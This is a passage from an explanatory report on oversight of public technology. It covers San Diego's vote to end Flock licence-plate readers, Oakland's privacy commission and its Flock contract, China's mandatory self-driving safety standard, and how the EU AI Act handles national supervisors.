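Two other things seem to have changed the council's mind. The first was residents' fear that federal immigration officers would get the data, which led one councilmember who had voted for the readers several times to withdraw support in October 2026. The council's budget committee then voted 4–0 to drop the readers. Gloria accused opponents of "making life easier for criminals", and Wahl said the readers had helped in more than 900 cases (PANA's *With unanimous committee vote, San Diego moves closer to turning off Flock* (2026)). The second was a report on 12 November that the police had allegedly used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Another supporter on the council changed sides the same day.

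Gloria then promised not to veto the council's decision, and on 16 November the council ended the programme, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a repost of a KPBS report. By noon the next day, only two police administrators still had access to the system, to wind it down. *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026) also links the vote to concerns about privacy and police abuse.

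The ordinance made this outcome easier, though the board did not cause it. The council voted during its annual review, which its president moved up from December, so opponents did not need to find a way to reopen a contract. The council suspended a system that its own police wanted, without an order from a higher authority. Bringing the readers back would also need approval from the council, which does not use them. The ordinance did less to aid investigation. The public learned of the alleged misuse from the news, and the police write the annual reports, which critics say are too heavily redacted.

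### Oakland's commission

Oakland, California, has an older privacy commission with similar powers, but its advice fared worse. In autumn 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a new surveillance contract with Flock Safety, and a council committee then rejected the $2.25 million deal (Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025)). The same week, Brian Hofer, the commission's former chair, sued the city over the police department's use of Flock's cameras (Oakland North, 2025).

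Within weeks the full council approved a contract anyway. According to Hoodline (2025), two commissioners had resigned in frustration the month before. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) shows that two of the commission's nine seats were already vacant in September. The police pointed to a 42% fall in vehicle theft in 2025, though thefts can fall for many reasons.

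The objections did change the deal. Particle News, which summarises other outlets' reports, lists amendments that ban sharing data with immigration authorities, require two people to approve any new sharing, and order independent audits every three months. If the city carries out the audits, Oakland will have an outside check on how the police use the data, which San Diego lacked. The commission was also still at work in April 2026, when it was reviewing a police tool that records whom a suspect contacts, and a member moved to send the report to the council with a favourable recommendation (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026)).

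Neither city's board can refuse anything, so both depend on councillors who want their advice. Usefully, unlike a Chinese city's expert committee, they make their votes, reasons and dissents public, so a councillor who ignores their advice has to do so openly.

### China's national safety standard

A higher level of government can also set a minimum standard that no city may lower. Chinese ministries did this for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles in August 2026, when they issued a mandatory standard for self-driving systems that takes effect in July 2027. *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (Chi, 2026) reports that a system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. Officials will assess the manufacturer's capability, review its safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended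 use) and run tests to confirm the results.

It is very hard to prove from accident records that a robotaxi is as safe as a competent human driver. Suppose competent drivers cause one fatal crash every 100 million kilometres. To be 95% sure that its robotaxis do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash, and it would arguably have to start again after a large software update. Officials will therefore have to judge mostly from simulations, track tests and the company's own reasoning. This favours the side with more engineers, which is usually the company. A national ministry can hire specialists once for the whole country, but each city now has to find its own.

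Carmakers helped to write the standard. Chi lists 18 vehicle manufacturers, including Xpeng and Geely, five driving-technology firms, including a Baidu subsidiary, and eight suppliers and testing bodies. The companies know the technology best, and foreign makers such as Volkswagen and BMW also took part, which makes it harder to write rules that favour one city's preferred company. The standard also became stricter during drafting, since the 2024 version would have been only a recommendation. But companies that agree on a standard can still leave out requirements that would be expensive for all of them.

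The standard could affect whether Wuhan officials refuse or limit permits. An official who doubts a company's cars would have a national rule to cite, and the company could not avoid it by moving to a more lenient city. The standard would also give cities a common basis for reviews like those the ministries requested after Baidu's cars stopped. These benefits may come late, however. In Shanghai, a vehicle needs national product approval or an equivalent only at the last of four stages, so robotaxis might carry paying passengers for years before the standard fully applied to them.

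The other four signs would stay much as they are. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Xinhua and Zhang, 2026) describes duties for manufacturers, which must manage risks from design to operation, test before deployment and tell users about a system's limits. These duties leave open which department investigates a failure, whether the city publishes the cause and who approves a restart.

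### The EU's rules on supervisors

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for supervisors as well as companies. Article 70 requires each member state to name national authorities that use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and to give them enough money and skilled staff. National supervision would also move the decision from the city to a national authority.

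The EU AI Act requires independent supervisors, but countries can read this requirement loosely. Italy's 2025 law carrying out the act created two new dual mandates by dividing supervision between the government's digital agency and its cybersecurity agency and giving both a duty to promote AI.

The Act would do little about robotaxis, because it leaves cars almost entirely to the EU's vehicle approval laws. It matters more for AI that cities run themselves. Systems that help decide who receives welfare count as high-risk, which would probably include a model like the one Amsterdam abandoned. Before using one, a public body has to assess its effect on people's rights and register the system in an EU database. But developers certify welfare systems without outside approval, so a city that built its own model would also be the one certifying it.

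The Act's effects should be clearer after something goes wrong. Developers have to report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days, and the authority can demand documents, order corrections or take a system out of use. That could give cities an outside investigator with the power to suspend systems. The Act does not require anyone to publish the cause of an incident, and it does not create a permit that an authority could refuse beforehand.

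Each EU member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies, including cities, for breaking the rules on high-risk systems, whereas companies risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. EU data protection law gives member states a similar choice. Germany exempted its public authorities, while the Dutch regulator fined the national tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawfully processing data on childcare benefit applicants. Taxpayers ultimately pay such a fine, which weakens it as a punishment, but the regulator also had to state publicly what the authority had done wrong.

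Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for systems such as welfare models and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. During such a delay, a supervisor dealing with a city could mainly enforce the Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, and its duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.
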